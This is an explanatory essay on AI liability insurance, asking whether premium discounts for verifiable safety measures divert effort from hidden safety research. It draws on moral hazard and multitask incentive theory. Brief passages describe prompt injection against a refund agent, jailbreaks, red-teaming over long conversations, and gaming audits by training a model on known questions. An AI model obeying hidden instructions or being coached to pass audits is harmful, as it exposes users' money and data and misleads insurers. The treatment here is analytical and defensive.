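# Do insurers' rewards for visible AI safety measures draw effort away from safety work they cannot check?

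## What is the concern, and which ideas does it rest on?

The concern is that if insurers charge artificial intelligence (AI) companies less for having tests and certificates, the companies will do less safety research that insurers cannot easily check. Under AI liability insurance, a company pays a premium, and the insurer agrees to pay the damages the company owes when its AI system harms someone. An insurer that wants to charge careful companies less than careless ones can rely only on what it can check, such as test results, a certificate from an outside auditor, or a written framework setting out when the company will halt a release. Much safety work produces no such evidence. For example, interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model arrives at its outputs, may reduce the risk a lot or hardly at all, and outsiders have little means of telling which.

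Visible safety work is work whose amount and quality an insurer can verify at reasonable cost and write into a contract. Hidden safety work is all other work that affects risk, including work the insurer knows about but cannot verify.

Suppose a developer employs ten people on safety. Two run tests and keep the records, and eight do research that no auditor can grade. Its insurer quotes a premium of $2 million and offers $300,000 off for a certificate, which will take five people half a year to get. The developer can hire three more people, move three off research, or turn down the discount. If it can't find suitable staff in time, it has to weigh $300,000 against six months of work by three researchers, for which the insurer offers nothing. Moving the researchers might still be worthwhile, because preparing for an audit can turn up real defects and some research leads nowhere. It raises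 risk only if their research would have prevented more harm than their audit work does.

*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper on tracing culpability in AI systems, supports rewards of this kind. It argues that insurers need documented, auditable criteria before they can price AI risk, and predicts a market that ties premiums to specific safety practices, as cyber insurance came to do. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) surveys the wider dispute over whether insurers make their customers safer. The critics' examples include insurers who encouraged policyholders to avoid liability through box-checking exercises. Trout, who works at an AI insurance company, thinks insurance could do real good in the AI industry under a carefully designed mandate.

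### How liability insurance works

The underwriter is the person or firm that decides whether to insure an applicant, at what price and on what terms. The Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation* describes an underwriting process with long application forms, checks such as site surveys for environmental liability cover, and stiff penalties for applicants who misrepresent themselves. Policyholders who can prove that they take effective precautions pay less. The premium discount for an item of visible work is the amount by which it lowers the price.

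An insurance policy rarely pays for a whole loss. The policyholder pays the first part, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit. Suppose a developer has a deductible of $1 million and cover of up to $10 million above it, and a court orders it to pay $15 million. The developer pays the first $1 million, the insurer pays the next $10 million, and the developer pays the last $4 million. The developer's retained loss is the $5 million it pays in total, and the insurer's coverage share is two thirds.

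Economists usually begin with an actuarially fair premium, which equals the claims the insurer expects to pay, with nothing added for costs or profit. For a 10 percent chance of a $100,000 claim, the fair premium is $10,000.

### Moral hazard, and what the insurer can see

Moral hazard is the fall in care that occurs because someone else pays for part of the loss. *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023) attributes it to the policyholder bearing the whole cost of avoiding an accident but, once insured, getting only part of the benefit. The policyholder need not be acting in bad faith. Trout attributes the size of moral hazard mainly to policy limits, since higher limits leave the policyholder with less at stake. Trout also lists remedies for insurers, including deductibles, premiums based on each customer's own risk, monitoring, and refusal to pay when a policyholder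 has broken the policy's terms.

How well those remedies work depends on what the insurer can observe. In *On Moral Hazard and Insurance* (1979), the legal economist Steven Shavell treated care that the insurer observes and care that it does not as separate problems. He extended this distinction to liability in *On Liability and Insurance* (1982) and gave the clearest numbers in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance* (2000).

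If a firm faces a 10 percent chance of causing a $100,000 harm, and a $1,000 precaution would cut that chance to 7 percent, the precaution reduces expected harm by $3,000. Shavell calls a precaution that is worth its cost "cost-justified". If the insurer can see whether the firm has taken the precaution, taking it lowers the fair premium for full cover from $10,000 to $7,000. The firm then spends $1,000 to save $3,000, so it takes the right amount of care even though it carries none of the risk.

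If the insurer cannot see the precaution, a fully insured firm has no reason to take it, so the chance of harm stays at 10 percent and the premium at $10,000. Shavell's solution is partial cover. With $60,000 of insurance, the firm would bear $40,000 of any loss, so the precaution would save it 3 percent of $40,000, or $1,200, which is more than the $1,000 cost. The insurer can infer the 7 percent risk from the policy's terms, or from the claims record of firms that buy such policies, and charge $4,200 without monitoring the firm.

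| | Precaution seen, full cover | Precaution unseen, full cover | Precaution unseen, $60,000 cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the firm take it? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Premium | $7,000 | $10,000 | $4,200 |
| Cost of precaution | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Expected retained loss | $0 | $0 | $2,800 |
| Firm's total expected cost | $8,000 | $10,000 | $8,000 |

On average, the firm pays the same under partial cover as it would if the insurer could check all its safety work. But because the insurer cannot, the firm has to bear a 7 percent chance of losing $40,000. A cautious firm may find that risk too great, and Shavell notes that in some circumstances the partial cover a firm prefers will not lead it to take a worthwhile precaution.

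The same reasoning applies when care varies by degree. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the chance of an accident and *h* the harm. Society wants the firm to minimise *x + p(x)h*, so the firm should spend until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. If the insurer can see *x* and covers the whole loss, it charges a premium of *p(x)h*, and the firm minimises the same sum. If the insurer cannot see *x* and covers a share *s* of the loss, the firm's choice of *x* does not affect its premium. A firm that cares only about average cost then minimises *x + (1 − s)p(x)h*. It stops spending once the last dollar prevents 1/(1 − *s*) dollars of expected harm, which is $2.50 when the insurer covers 60 percent. The firm would still take Shavell's precaution, which prevents $3 of expected harm per dollar, but would not if the insurer covered more than two thirds of the loss.

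Shavell concludes that liability insurance is socially desirable, whether or not the insurer can observe the firm's care, if the firm must pay for all the harm it causes and has the money to do so. If the firm lacks the money, whether insurance is desirable depends on whether the insurer can observe its care. A firm with assets of only $20,000 gains $600 from the $1,000 precaution, so it will probably not take it. If that firm must buy full cover, it will take the right amount of care if the insurer can observe its care, and no care otherwise.

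### Care with several parts

Both of Shavell's cases treat care as a single thing that the insurer either sees or does not see, but a real warehouse needs precautions of both kinds. In one example from *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (Shavell 2002), the precaution is a set of fire extinguishers, which an inspector can count. They cut the chance of a $1 million fire liability from 5 percent to 1 percent, so the fair premium falls by $40,000. In a separate example, the precaution is care in handling flammable materials, which an insurer would find harder to check. With full cover, a warehouse owner will buy the extinguishers at any price below $40,000 but has no premium-related reason to train staff to handle the materials safely.

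Shavell does consider care with several parts when the observer is a court. Under the negligence rule, an injurer pays only if its care fell short of a standard that the court sets. A court can judge a driver's speed but is unlikely to learn how often the driver checks the rear-view mirror, so the standard leaves out mirror checks and the driver has no legal motive to make them. Strict liability avoids this problem because the injurer pays for any harm it causes, which gives the driver reason to take every precaution that prevents harm. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, states the result for any component of care that a court cannot observe. Insurance brings the problem back, because once an insurer takes over the loss, the driver's financial reasons to be careful depend on the premium and any loss the driver still bears, and an insurer can't observe mirror checks any better than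 a court can.

Parra and Winter surveyed the field four decades after Shavell's first papers and still listed care that takes several forms among the extensions worth exploring in depth. Their example is a household that can lock its doors, leave lights on, fit deadbolts or buy an alarm. An insurer can write some of these precautions into a contract more easily than others. They suggest studying the problem with Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 model of workers who have more than one task.

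A driver who gets no credit for checking the mirror may not check it often enough, but a rule about speed makes this worse only if watching the speedometer takes the driver's eyes off the mirror. Likewise, a discount for a certificate reduces unrewarded research only if certification work and research compete for the same people, money or management attention. They do in the invented case, because the developer could not hire. A developer with staff to spare would collect the $300,000 without cutting its research.

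### Moral hazard, effort substitution and gaming

In *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, a study of waiting-time targets in English emergency departments, Kelman and Friedman (2009) distinguish two of the failures that critics of measurement often confuse. Effort substitution is reducing effort on unmeasured work. Gaming is making measured performance look better when it is not. They found neither in the hospitals, so targets do not automatically cause either. In insurance, moral hazard must also be distinguished from both.

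Moral hazard is a fall in the total amount of care. It would occur if the developer bought cover and then let two of its researchers go because the insurer would now pay most of any loss. Effort substitution moves effort from one task to another without changing the total. It would occur if all ten safety staff stayed but five worked on the audit where two did before. The three who moved would be doing real work, though perhaps less useful work. Gaming corrupts the proxy, the measurable item that the insurer uses in place of the risk itself. For example, the two testers might find out which questions the auditor will put to the model and train it to answer those, which would raise the score but leave the model as dangerous as before.

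Moral hazard and effort substitution also have different causes. Moral hazard comes from the cover, so testing for it means comparing a developer with insurance to the same developer without it. Effort substitution, as meant here, comes from the discount, so testing for it means comparing two policies with the same cover, only one of which rewards the certificate. If a survey found less interpretability research at insured companies than at uninsured ones, either effect could explain the result. Gaming and effort substitution also need different fixes. Changing the audit questions every year makes coaching harder, but it doesn't return the three people to their research.

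### Seeing and proving

An underwriter may know that a developer does good research and still be unable to reward it by contract. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), the scientific background to that year's economics prize, explains why. In the standard model of moral hazard, payment cannot depend directly on what the other party does, usually because nobody else can see it. Even when others can, a court may be unable to establish what happened. Interpretability research closely fits the Academy's example of a researcher whom a company hires to develop a new technology. The two sides cannot specify the innovation in advance, and afterwards they may be unable to prove either its quality or its effect on profit.

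Before a policy starts, an underwriter can visit the laboratory and quote a lower price if the staff impress her, without having to convince a court. Once the developer has signed, however, it can move those staff to other work. To prevent that, the policy needs a condition that someone can check. Shavell observes that checking after an accident can be as effective as checking before, since the insurer can refuse to pay if care fell below a stipulated level. This works for a clause requiring fire extinguishers, but one requiring "good interpretability research" would give a judge no standard to apply. Even where proof is possible, it costs money, and *Two Advantages of the Negligence Rule Over Strict Liability* (Lando, 2020) lists the cost of verification after the event among the reasons why insurance contracts stay incomplete.

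Insurers can make some use of information they could not prove in court. Hermalin and Katz (1991), in *Moral Hazard and Verifiability*, show that when one party sees a signal of the other's conduct but cannot prove it in court, renegotiating the contract can leave both better off. Renewing a policy each year is loosely similar to renegotiating it. If a developer's research team has shrunk, an underwriter can ask for a higher premium the next year without having to prove the change. This works only if she notices it and no rival insurer offers the developer the old price.

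## What do AI insurers look at and reward today?

Most of the AI risk that insurers carry comes from policies that never mention AI. If a company's chatbot gives a client ruinous advice, the company's ordinary professional liability insurer may have to pay because the policy doesn't exclude the claim. Insurers call this silent coverage. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that, as of March 2026, silent coverage made up more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents, which are systems that take a general instruction, make a plan and carry it out with little or no human oversight. Insurers have not priced that exposure and often ask nothing about it. A company with silent coverage therefore gets no discount for a safety certificate or for safety research, so its insurer gives it no reason to move staff between the two.

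### Exclusions and dedicated policies

Silent coverage, where a policy covers AI losses without mentioning AI, is shrinking. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability policies using standard wording from the Insurance Services Office, an industry body that drafts policy forms. The wording defines generative AI as any system that learns from data and can create content or responses, so the same exclusion applies to a program that drafts slogans and an agent that moves money.

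More than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators had approved over 80 percent of such requests by late April. Approval lets an insurer use an exclusion but does not show how many policies now contain one. CSIS thinks exclusions could become normal for the first time in the next round of renewals. In November, *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) described exclusions as spreading through general liability policies and through errors-and-omissions policies, which pay for mistakes in professional or technical services.

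A company that wants explicit AI cover can buy an addition to an existing policy, often with a lower limit, or a separate policy. The highest limits are $25 million to $50 million. Trout and colleagues describe these products as expensive, hard to get and often narrow. The insurers that sell them look at different things. Beazley's underwriters ask set questions about AI governance before offering cover, while Munich Re evaluated a mortgage-screening tool itself and insures the tool's performance. CFC, another early seller, added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines in June 2026.

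These products mainly serve agent vendors, such as Cursor, ElevenLabs and Harvey, and the banks, hospitals and law firms that use agents. There are enough of these companies for an insurer to spread its risk among them, but most build on models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, which together have more than 80 percent of the market, so one flawed model could produce thousands of claims at once. For now, insurers protect themselves by keeping coverage limits low and excluding events such as a large outage at a model provider. Trout and colleagues recommend also excluding losses caused by defects in the underlying model. An insurer that will not pay for such defects has no reason to charge for them, or to care how much the developer spends on understanding the model.

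### What covers the frontier developers

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, also buy insurance, but much less than they could owe. OpenAI reportedly has about $300 million in coverage, according to CSIS. Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle copyright claims, and Semafor reported in October 2025 that the company would pay part of it from its own funds. Insurance of $300 million would cover one fifth of a settlement that size.

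On October 26, 2026, Anthropic filed a draft share prospectus, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), with the US securities regulator. In it, the company says its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the liabilities that AI incidents could create, according to Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). It adds that a single insurer, or even the whole industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Sellers' *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (2026) also reports that the filing discloses uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit, and rising costs for directors' and officers' insurance.

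Companies have legal reasons to list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, so the warning alone is weak evidence. The copyright settlement is better evidence because the actual loss exceeded what insurance paid.

Anthropic also says in the filing that it may delay, restrict or cancel a release if its evaluations show that a model needs more testing, and that doing so could lose it customers and weaken its competitive position. The company would bear those losses itself, and insurers would find it hard to reward this kind of safety work. If a delay averts a disaster much larger than the few hundred million dollars an insurer has at stake, the insurer gains only a small part of the benefit, so it could not afford to pay much for the delay even if it could verify the reasons for it.

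### One application, from questionnaire to price

Suppose a vendor sells a customer-service agent that reads shoppers' messages, looks up their orders and issues refunds. Under the procedure that Trout and colleagues recommend, the vendor first fills in a questionnaire. Besides the usual questions about revenue, sector and customers, the underwriter asks whether the agent deals with the public, whether it recommends actions or takes them, how much a human supervises it and how open-ended its task is. Applicants often give wrong answers on such forms, through misunderstanding or on purpose, and an annual form soon goes out of date when the vendor keeps changing its product.

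The underwriter also asks who is in charge of AI risk, what powers they have, and what their record is. Trout and colleagues rate these among the most useful questions an underwriter can ask. The underwriter can test the person's competence by asking them to explain a safeguard such as the "rule of two", which allows an agent at most two of three permissions: to process input from untrusted sources, to read private data, and to communicate externally or make important changes. The refund agent has all three, so a shopper could hide an instruction in a message and get the agent to pay out money or reveal someone else's order. A competent safety lead would see this risk and might require a human to approve refunds. If the safety lead had never heard of the problem, the underwriter would have reason to doubt how well the vendor manages AI risk.

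Next, an auditor checks technical controls, such as filters on the agent's inputs and outputs, limits on the systems it can access, and the ability to restore an earlier version. The auditor also reads the vendor's test logs, incident logs and response plans, and checks how staff take over when the agent has trouble. If the vendor already holds a certificate from a thorough audit, the underwriter can skip much of this. After an accident, the insurer may dispute a claim if the vendor misrepresented its certification or let it lapse.

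Documents show what the vendor has put in place, but the underwriter also needs to know how the agent behaves. Standard benchmarks allow a rough comparison with other systems. Trout and colleagues consider them useful for sorting applicants but less useful for pricing a particular product. For pricing, they prefer performance evaluations, which test the agent on the tasks it will face and might, for example, count how often it invents a refund policy. In red teaming, testers attack the agent to find out what they can make it do. These attacks should run over long conversations, because an agent that refuses a request the first time may give in by the tenth. If the product combines several agents, testers can also corrupt one agent's output and see whether the others contain the error or spread it.

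How much the tests reveal depends partly on how much access the vendor gives. Trout and colleagues want underwriters to reward deeper access with meaningfully lower premiums. This discount would reward developers for making hidden work easier to see, but access to a research team does not give an underwriter the skill to judge its research.

The underwriter then decides whether to offer cover and on what terms. This depends on how the agent will be used as well as on its certificate, because the same model with the same safeguards is far more dangerous trading shares for a broker than summarising documents inside a law firm. The assessment can also quickly go out of date, since the vendor can change its agent the week after the policy starts. Trout and colleagues propose repeating the tests during the policy and paying claims only if the vendor has kept up good practice.

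Few applicants go through all of this today. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that such thorough underwriting takes a lot of skilled labour and would put off many customers. They hope that standards, automation and data from model providers will make it cheaper, as automated scans of companies' systems did for cyber insurance.

### Four standards, and two kinds of check

Much of the reward for visible safety work will depend on which certificates insurers accept. Trout and colleagues compare four sets of requirements or guidance: ISO 42001, from the International Organization for Standardization; the AI Risk Management Framework, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST); STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group; and AIUC-1, from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC).

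The paper discloses a conflict of interest. Three of its authors, including the lead author, Cristian Trout, work for AIUC, which stands to gain if insurers follow the paper's advice to reward certification. They say they compared all four on the same points, relied on the published texts and recorded AIUC-1's disadvantages as well as its strengths. Their co-authors reviewed the comparison but take no position on whether AIUC-1 is better than the others.

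| | What it covers | What it requires on invented answers | Must the system reach a set score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | How an organisation manages machine learning systems of any kind | No mention; the organisation must define and document its own checks | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risks from machine learning of any kind, with a supplement on generative AI | Recommends ways to measure and reduce them, but mandates none | No; voluntary, with no certificate |
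| STAR for AI | Mainly the cybersecurity of systems built on language models | A general control for invalid outputs | No, though it requires reliability testing |
| AIUC-1 | Security, safety and reliability of agents that businesses use | Specific safeguards, such as filters that check answers against sources | Yes, in outside tests that testers repeat every quarter |

The last column shows the most important difference for an insurer, which is whether a check confirms that a safeguard exists or measures how well it works. Trout and colleagues use the example of a car. An inspector can check whether it has brakes, or measure whether it stops within a set distance. For an AI agent, an insurer can check whether it has any safeguard against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its rules, or measure how many jailbreaks succeed in a standard set of attacks.

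The two checks give the refund vendor different incentives. If it only has to show that a filter exists, it can install a cheap one and stop. But if its discount depends on how many attacks succeed, it gains from anything that makes the agent more resistant, including research the insurer never sees. Suppose one of the vendor's researchers finds out why the agent obeys instructions hidden in messages, and the vendor uses the finding to train it not to. The insurer cannot grade the research, but the vendor still earns the discount through a better test result. A discount based on test performance can therefore reward hidden work indirectly, but only if the work improves something the test measures. It does not reward work on dangers outside the test, and it is unclear how well the score tracks the risk.

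AIUC-1's precision also has drawbacks. It is more rigid and burdensome than the ISO standard, and because AIUC revises it every quarter, certified companies have to keep catching up. This may be harder for an agent vendor with three engineers than for a bank. The ISO standard leaves the details to the organisation, so it can be used for years and across many kinds of system. AIUC-1 also has no controls for the companies that supply the underlying model, so a vendor can earn the certificate without anyone examining the safety research at the frontier developer whose model it uses.

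### The premium formula

Trout and colleagues bring the findings together in a schematic formula:

*Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system specification × sector × accumulation loading) / (1 − profit margin)*

The first three terms give the expected loss. The next three adjust it for how the system is built, where it works and how likely it is to fail at the same time as other policyholders' systems. The division adds the insurer's profit. The invented figures below show how the formula might work for the refund agent, with exposure counted in conversations.

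| Term | Invented value | Where visible safety work can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Severity: size of a typical claim | $40,000 | Red teaming, which suggests how bad a failure could get |
| Probability: chance that a conversation leads to a claim | 1 in 1 million | Results of performance evaluations |
| Exposure: conversations in a year | 10 million | Usage records, which measure activity and not safety |
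| System specification: design and safeguards | 0.9 | Documented filters, access limits and human approval |
| Sector: where the agent works | 1.25 | Nowhere |
| Accumulation loading: risk of many claims at once | 1.2 | Perhaps a backup model from another provider |
| Profit margin | 10 percent | Nowhere |

The expected loss is $40,000 × 10, or $400,000. The three adjustments raise it to $540,000, and dividing by 0.9 gives a premium of $600,000. Because the terms multiply, cutting any one of the first six terms by 10 percent lowers the premium by $60,000. The premium falls to $300,000 if better test results persuade the underwriter to halve the probability, but it stays at $600,000 if the vendor's researchers remove an equally large danger that no test reveals.

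Visible safety work affects the premium most through the estimated probability of failure and the system specification, and an insurer could easily count the same work twice. A new filter might improve the agent's test results, which lowers the estimated probability, and also earn the agent a better design rating. Unless the underwriter corrects for the overlap, the vendor gets two discounts for one reduction in risk.

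The probability term also looks more precise than testing can make it. A few thousand test conversations would almost certainly not include a one-in-a-million failure, so the underwriter has to extrapolate from more common, milder mistakes. Trout and colleagues describe the results as rough estimates that stand in for the claims history AI insurers don't yet have.

Trout and colleagues want premiums to depend on exposure, meaning how much customers use the AI, which revenue and headcount may measure poorly. If the vendor decides that a new feature is too risky to release, nobody uses it, so it adds nothing to the premium, and the insurer doesn't need to know why the vendor held it back. This is a partial exception to the idea that insurers cannot reward restraint, but it works only when restraint lowers usage. A developer that keeps customers on an older, safer model instead of moving them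 to a newer one has just as many conversations to insure.

### Precedents for discounts

Other kinds of insurance suggest how such rewards might develop. In response to premium rises in the 1970s, American malpractice insurers and the anaesthesiologists' professional society started a programme to study past claims together and draw safer practices from them. Anaesthesiologists who adopted the practices got 15 to 25 percent off their premiums, according to Trout and colleagues. Deaths fell from about 1 in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to 1 in 100,000 in the 1990s. Many observers give the programme much of the credit, but we can't tell from the fall alone how much of it came from the practices, let alone from the discount.

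The malpractice insurers studied claims to learn what had hurt patients, then rewarded practices that addressed those causes. AI insurers have few claims to study, so they have to choose what to reward before they know whether it prevents losses.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, American nuclear operators set up an institute to accredit them, inspect their plants and pool data on incidents, and insurers rewarded the results with lower premiums. The inspectors came from the nuclear industry, so they could judge the quality of work that an ordinary insurance inspector could only record as present or absent. This makes the nuclear case a better model for insuring safety research than a checklist.

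Property insurance has the closest equivalent to the composite score that Trout and colleagues want for agents. The Insurance Services Office rates a community's fire protection from 0 to 105.5 based on its emergency communications, water supply, and fire department equipment and training, and a better rating brings lower premiums. A parallel schedule uses more than 1,200 data points to grade how well communities adopt and enforce building codes. As evidence that the schedules work, Trout and colleagues cite a finding that updated building codes return $11 for every $1 they cost. This finding supports the codes, but it doesn't show that the grades measure enforcement accurately or that communities keep up safety work the schedules don't count.

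### Do premiums respond only to what a company can document?

For most companies today, insurers look at and reward AI safety work less than the concern about hidden work assumes. Where AI risk sits in silent coverage, the price depends on the usual facts about the business, such as revenue and sector, and neither a certificate nor a research team changes it. Even insurers who want to reward documented safety work have trouble checking it. According to CSIS, the most basic obstacle to insuring AI is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run, how customers govern them, or whether the controls customers describe exist.

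Where underwriters do look closely, a good impression of the staff can lower the price, or win cover for a company that would have failed a checklist. The formula has no term for competence or track record, so an underwriter would have to reflect her judgment of them in another term or in the decision to offer cover. Underwriters who judge staff this way can reward some hidden work, because people who do good research tend to give better answers about how their systems fail, but they can also end up rewarding people who are merely good at interviews.

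Two surveys give some reason to doubt underwriters' current judgment of AI risk. Nearly half of the insurers in a survey of Lloyd's Market Association members, almost all of them underwriters, thought their policyholders managed AI risk adequately. In a Deloitte survey, only one in five businesses reported a mature model for governing autonomous agents. The surveys asked different people different questions, and underwriters may have chosen to insure better-run companies, though Trout and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gap. If underwriters are too optimistic, moving from personal judgment to audits and tests could make premiums match risk better, even though they would reward a narrower range of safety work.

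Besides offering discounts, insurers can reward visible work by making it a minimum condition for cover. Many companies refuse to deal with uninsured suppliers, so if underwriters require a certificate, a vendor without one may lose customers worth far more than any saving on its premium. The vendor would then have a stronger reason to assign its safety staff to getting the certificate. Trout and colleagues want reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, to encourage such minimum conditions. They expect underwriters to have trouble imposing them alone, because when insurers compete hard for business, applicants can go to an underwriter that asks for less.

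## Why can a reward for visible work reduce hidden work?

People often do useful work that nobody pays them for. If someone starts paying them for a different task, they may do less of the unpaid work, because the paid task takes more of their time and energy. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out when this happens and how large the payment should then be. In their model, a principal wants work done and an agent does it. In AI insurance, the insurer would be the principal and the developer the agent.

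Most earlier models of this kind gave the agent a single task, so pay could affect only how hard the agent worked. With several tasks, pay also affects how the agent divides attention among them. Holmstrom and Milgrom's opening example is a dispute over paying teachers according to their students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect students' curiosity, creative thinking, and speaking and writing skills, and thought a fixed salary would be better than pay based on the few things that tests can measure.

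### One teacher, two tasks

Suppose a teacher divides her week between drilling basic skills and leading discussions that teach students to think. The school can roughly measure the drilling through test scores, but it has no way to measure the discussions. She enjoys her job up to a point, so without a bonus she works 40 hours, 20 on each task. At those hours, doing a little more or a little less of either would make her no happier.

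The school now pays a bonus for each hour of drill it infers from the scores. The teacher adds drill until another hour would be too tiresome to be worth the bonus. The extra drill leaves her with less energy for discussion, so she does less of it. In the invented figures below, she cuts one hour of discussion for every two hours of drill she adds. An hour of drill is worth $36 to the school and an hour of discussion $60.

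| Bonus per hour of drill | Hours of drill | Hours of discussion | Weekly gain to school and teacher together, compared with no bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 20 | 20 | $0 |
| $6 | 28 | 16 | $24 |
| $12 | 36 | 12 | $0 |
| $18 | 44 | 8 | −$72 |

The last column shows the value of the teacher's teaching minus the cost of her effort. It excludes the bonus, which only moves money from the school to her. The cost of her effort, in dollars, is *½t₁² + ½t₂² + ½t₁t₂ − 30(t₁ + t₂)*, where *t₁* is hours of drill and *t₂* is hours of discussion.

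An $18 bonus leaves the teacher and the school $72 a week worse off. The school might still think it a success, because the teacher works 52 hours instead of 40 and her students' scores rise. The best bonus is $6, and even that cuts discussion by four hours. A small enough reward for visible work can therefore do more good than harm even when it reduces hidden work.

### The formula for the best reward

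Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula gives the best bonus when the principal can measure task 1, with some error, and cannot measure task 2 at all:

*α₁ = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + r s₁²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂))*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value for the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| *α₁* | Bonus per unit of measured work | $6, from the formula |
| *B₁* | Value to the principal of one more hour of drill | $36 |
| *B₂* | Value to the principal of one more hour of discussion | $60 |
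| *C₁₁* | How much an extra hour of drill raises the cost to the agent of the next hour of drill | $1 |
| *C₂₂* | How much an extra hour of discussion raises the cost of the next hour of discussion | $1 |
| *C₁₂* | How much an extra hour of drill raises the cost of the next hour of discussion | 50 cents |
| *r* | The agent's dislike of risk | 0 |
| *s₁²* | Variance of the measurement error, meaning how far scores tend to stray from the drill they stand for | Any, because *r* is 0 |

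The top line is the value of an extra hour of drill minus the value of the discussion it displaces. For each extra hour of drill, the teacher gives up *C₁₂/C₂₂* hours of discussion, which is half an hour here, so the top line is $36 − ½ × $60, or $6.

The denominator accounts for risk. Test scores depend partly on luck, so a bonus makes the teacher's income uncertain, and a cautious teacher will want a higher salary to make up for it. The noisier the scores and the more cautious the teacher, the smaller the best bonus. The term in brackets measures how hard it is to get her to do more drill. It equals ¾ here, so each extra dollar of bonus produces 1⅓ more hours of drill. If she responded less, the school would be putting her income at risk for little return. If *r* times *s₁²* were 4/3, the denominator would be 2 and the best bonus would fall from $6 to $3.

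Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that pay rises in proportion to measured performance, whereas a discount for a certificate is usually all or nothing. *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström's Nobel lecture (2018), gives the example of a salesperson who earns a bonus only if she meets a monthly target. If she has already met it, or is too far behind to reach it, she may push sales into the next month. Similarly, a developer just short of a certificate's standard would have the strongest reason to move staff from hidden to visible work, while one that had already passed, or had no hope of passing, would gain little from doing so.

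### Substitutes and complements

The direction of the effect depends on *C₁₂*. If it is positive, the tasks are substitutes, and more drill makes discussion harder for the teacher. If it is zero, drill has no effect on discussion, and ignoring risk, the school should pay the teacher the full $36. If it is negative, the tasks are complements. For example, students who read fluently may be easier to lead in a discussion. If *C₁₂* were minus 50 cents, each extra hour of drill would bring half an hour more discussion, and the best bonus would be $66, well above the value of the drill alone.

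The best reward can also be negative. If *C₁₂* were 80 cents, an extra hour of drill worth $36 would displace discussion worth $48, so the school should charge the teacher $12 for it. In practice, she could avoid the charge by letting scores fall. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that the best reward may be zero when agents can lower their measured performance at no cost, even if the task is desirable and the principal can measure it perfectly. Similarly, if an insurer charged developers more for having a certificate, they would stop showing it.

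When visible and hidden work compete for an agent's time, visible work responds more strongly to pay, because the agent can take time from the hidden work. This shrinks the denominator in the formula for the best reward. If the hidden work is worth very little, the best reward can be higher than it would be for unrelated tasks. Competition therefore justifies a smaller reward only if the hidden work is valuable as well as easy to displace.

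AI safety work probably includes both substitutes and complements. Audit work and research compete for the same staff, but research that explains why a certain kind of attack works may make the next round of testing cheaper. A company can reduce the competition for staff by dividing the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the rest to another, with weak ones. A developer could similarly pay a testing team for results and its researchers fixed salaries, though the two teams would still compete for money and computing power.

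Trends in published research do not show which effect is stronger. *Whose Safety?* (2026) finds that work on interpreting and understanding models fell from 55.9 percent of AI safety papers in 2020 to 32.5 percent in 2025, while work on attacking, defending and constraining models rose from 18 to 60 percent. The paper links the change to the spread of chat models, and insurers were rewarding almost no safety work at the time. The amount of work on interpreting and understanding models could also have grown while its share fell, and the formula concerns the amount.

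### When the best reward is none

The teacher's school should pay some bonus, but Proposition 1 of Holmstrom and Milgrom's paper describes a case in which the employer should pay none. A homeowner hires a contractor to remodel a house and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, helpful advice or attention to detail. The proposition assumes that the unmeasured work is essential, so the job is worth nothing to the owner without it, however quickly he finishes. It also assumes that the two kinds of work are perfect substitutes for the contractor, meaning he cares only about his total hours, not how he divides them.

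Suppose a contractor is content to work 40 hours a week for a fixed fee and does not mind how he spends them. He will follow the owner's instructions, so the owner can ask for the best mix of speed and care. If the owner then adds even a tiny bonus for speed, the contractor can earn more without working more by moving hours from care to speed. He moves all of them, and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for speed would not help either, because it would make him stop trying to be quick, and the owner could get that, or something better, just by asking. The best contract is therefore the fixed fee alone.

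This argument holds even if the contractor is indifferent to risk. Holmstrom and Milgrom use it to explain why contracts for home remodelling rarely reward finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive, while contracts for commercial buildings often do. Commercial work is more standardised, so buyers can specify and check its quality. They acknowledge that home remodelling contracts may instead lack these rewards because homeowners often change the design partway through, which would void any deadline clause.

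Neither assumption fits AI safety work well. A developer that tested its models thoroughly but did no interpretability research would presumably still have safer models than one that did neither, so the research is not essential in the proposition's sense. Safety staff are not perfect substitutes either, because someone trained to study a model's internals may be slow at preparing an audit, and may dislike it. If the contractor took some pride in careful work, he would not abandon it for a tiny bonus. The proposition is better read as a limiting case. A real market comes closer to it as staff become more interchangeable and hidden work becomes more important.

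### Would a developer do hidden work anyway?

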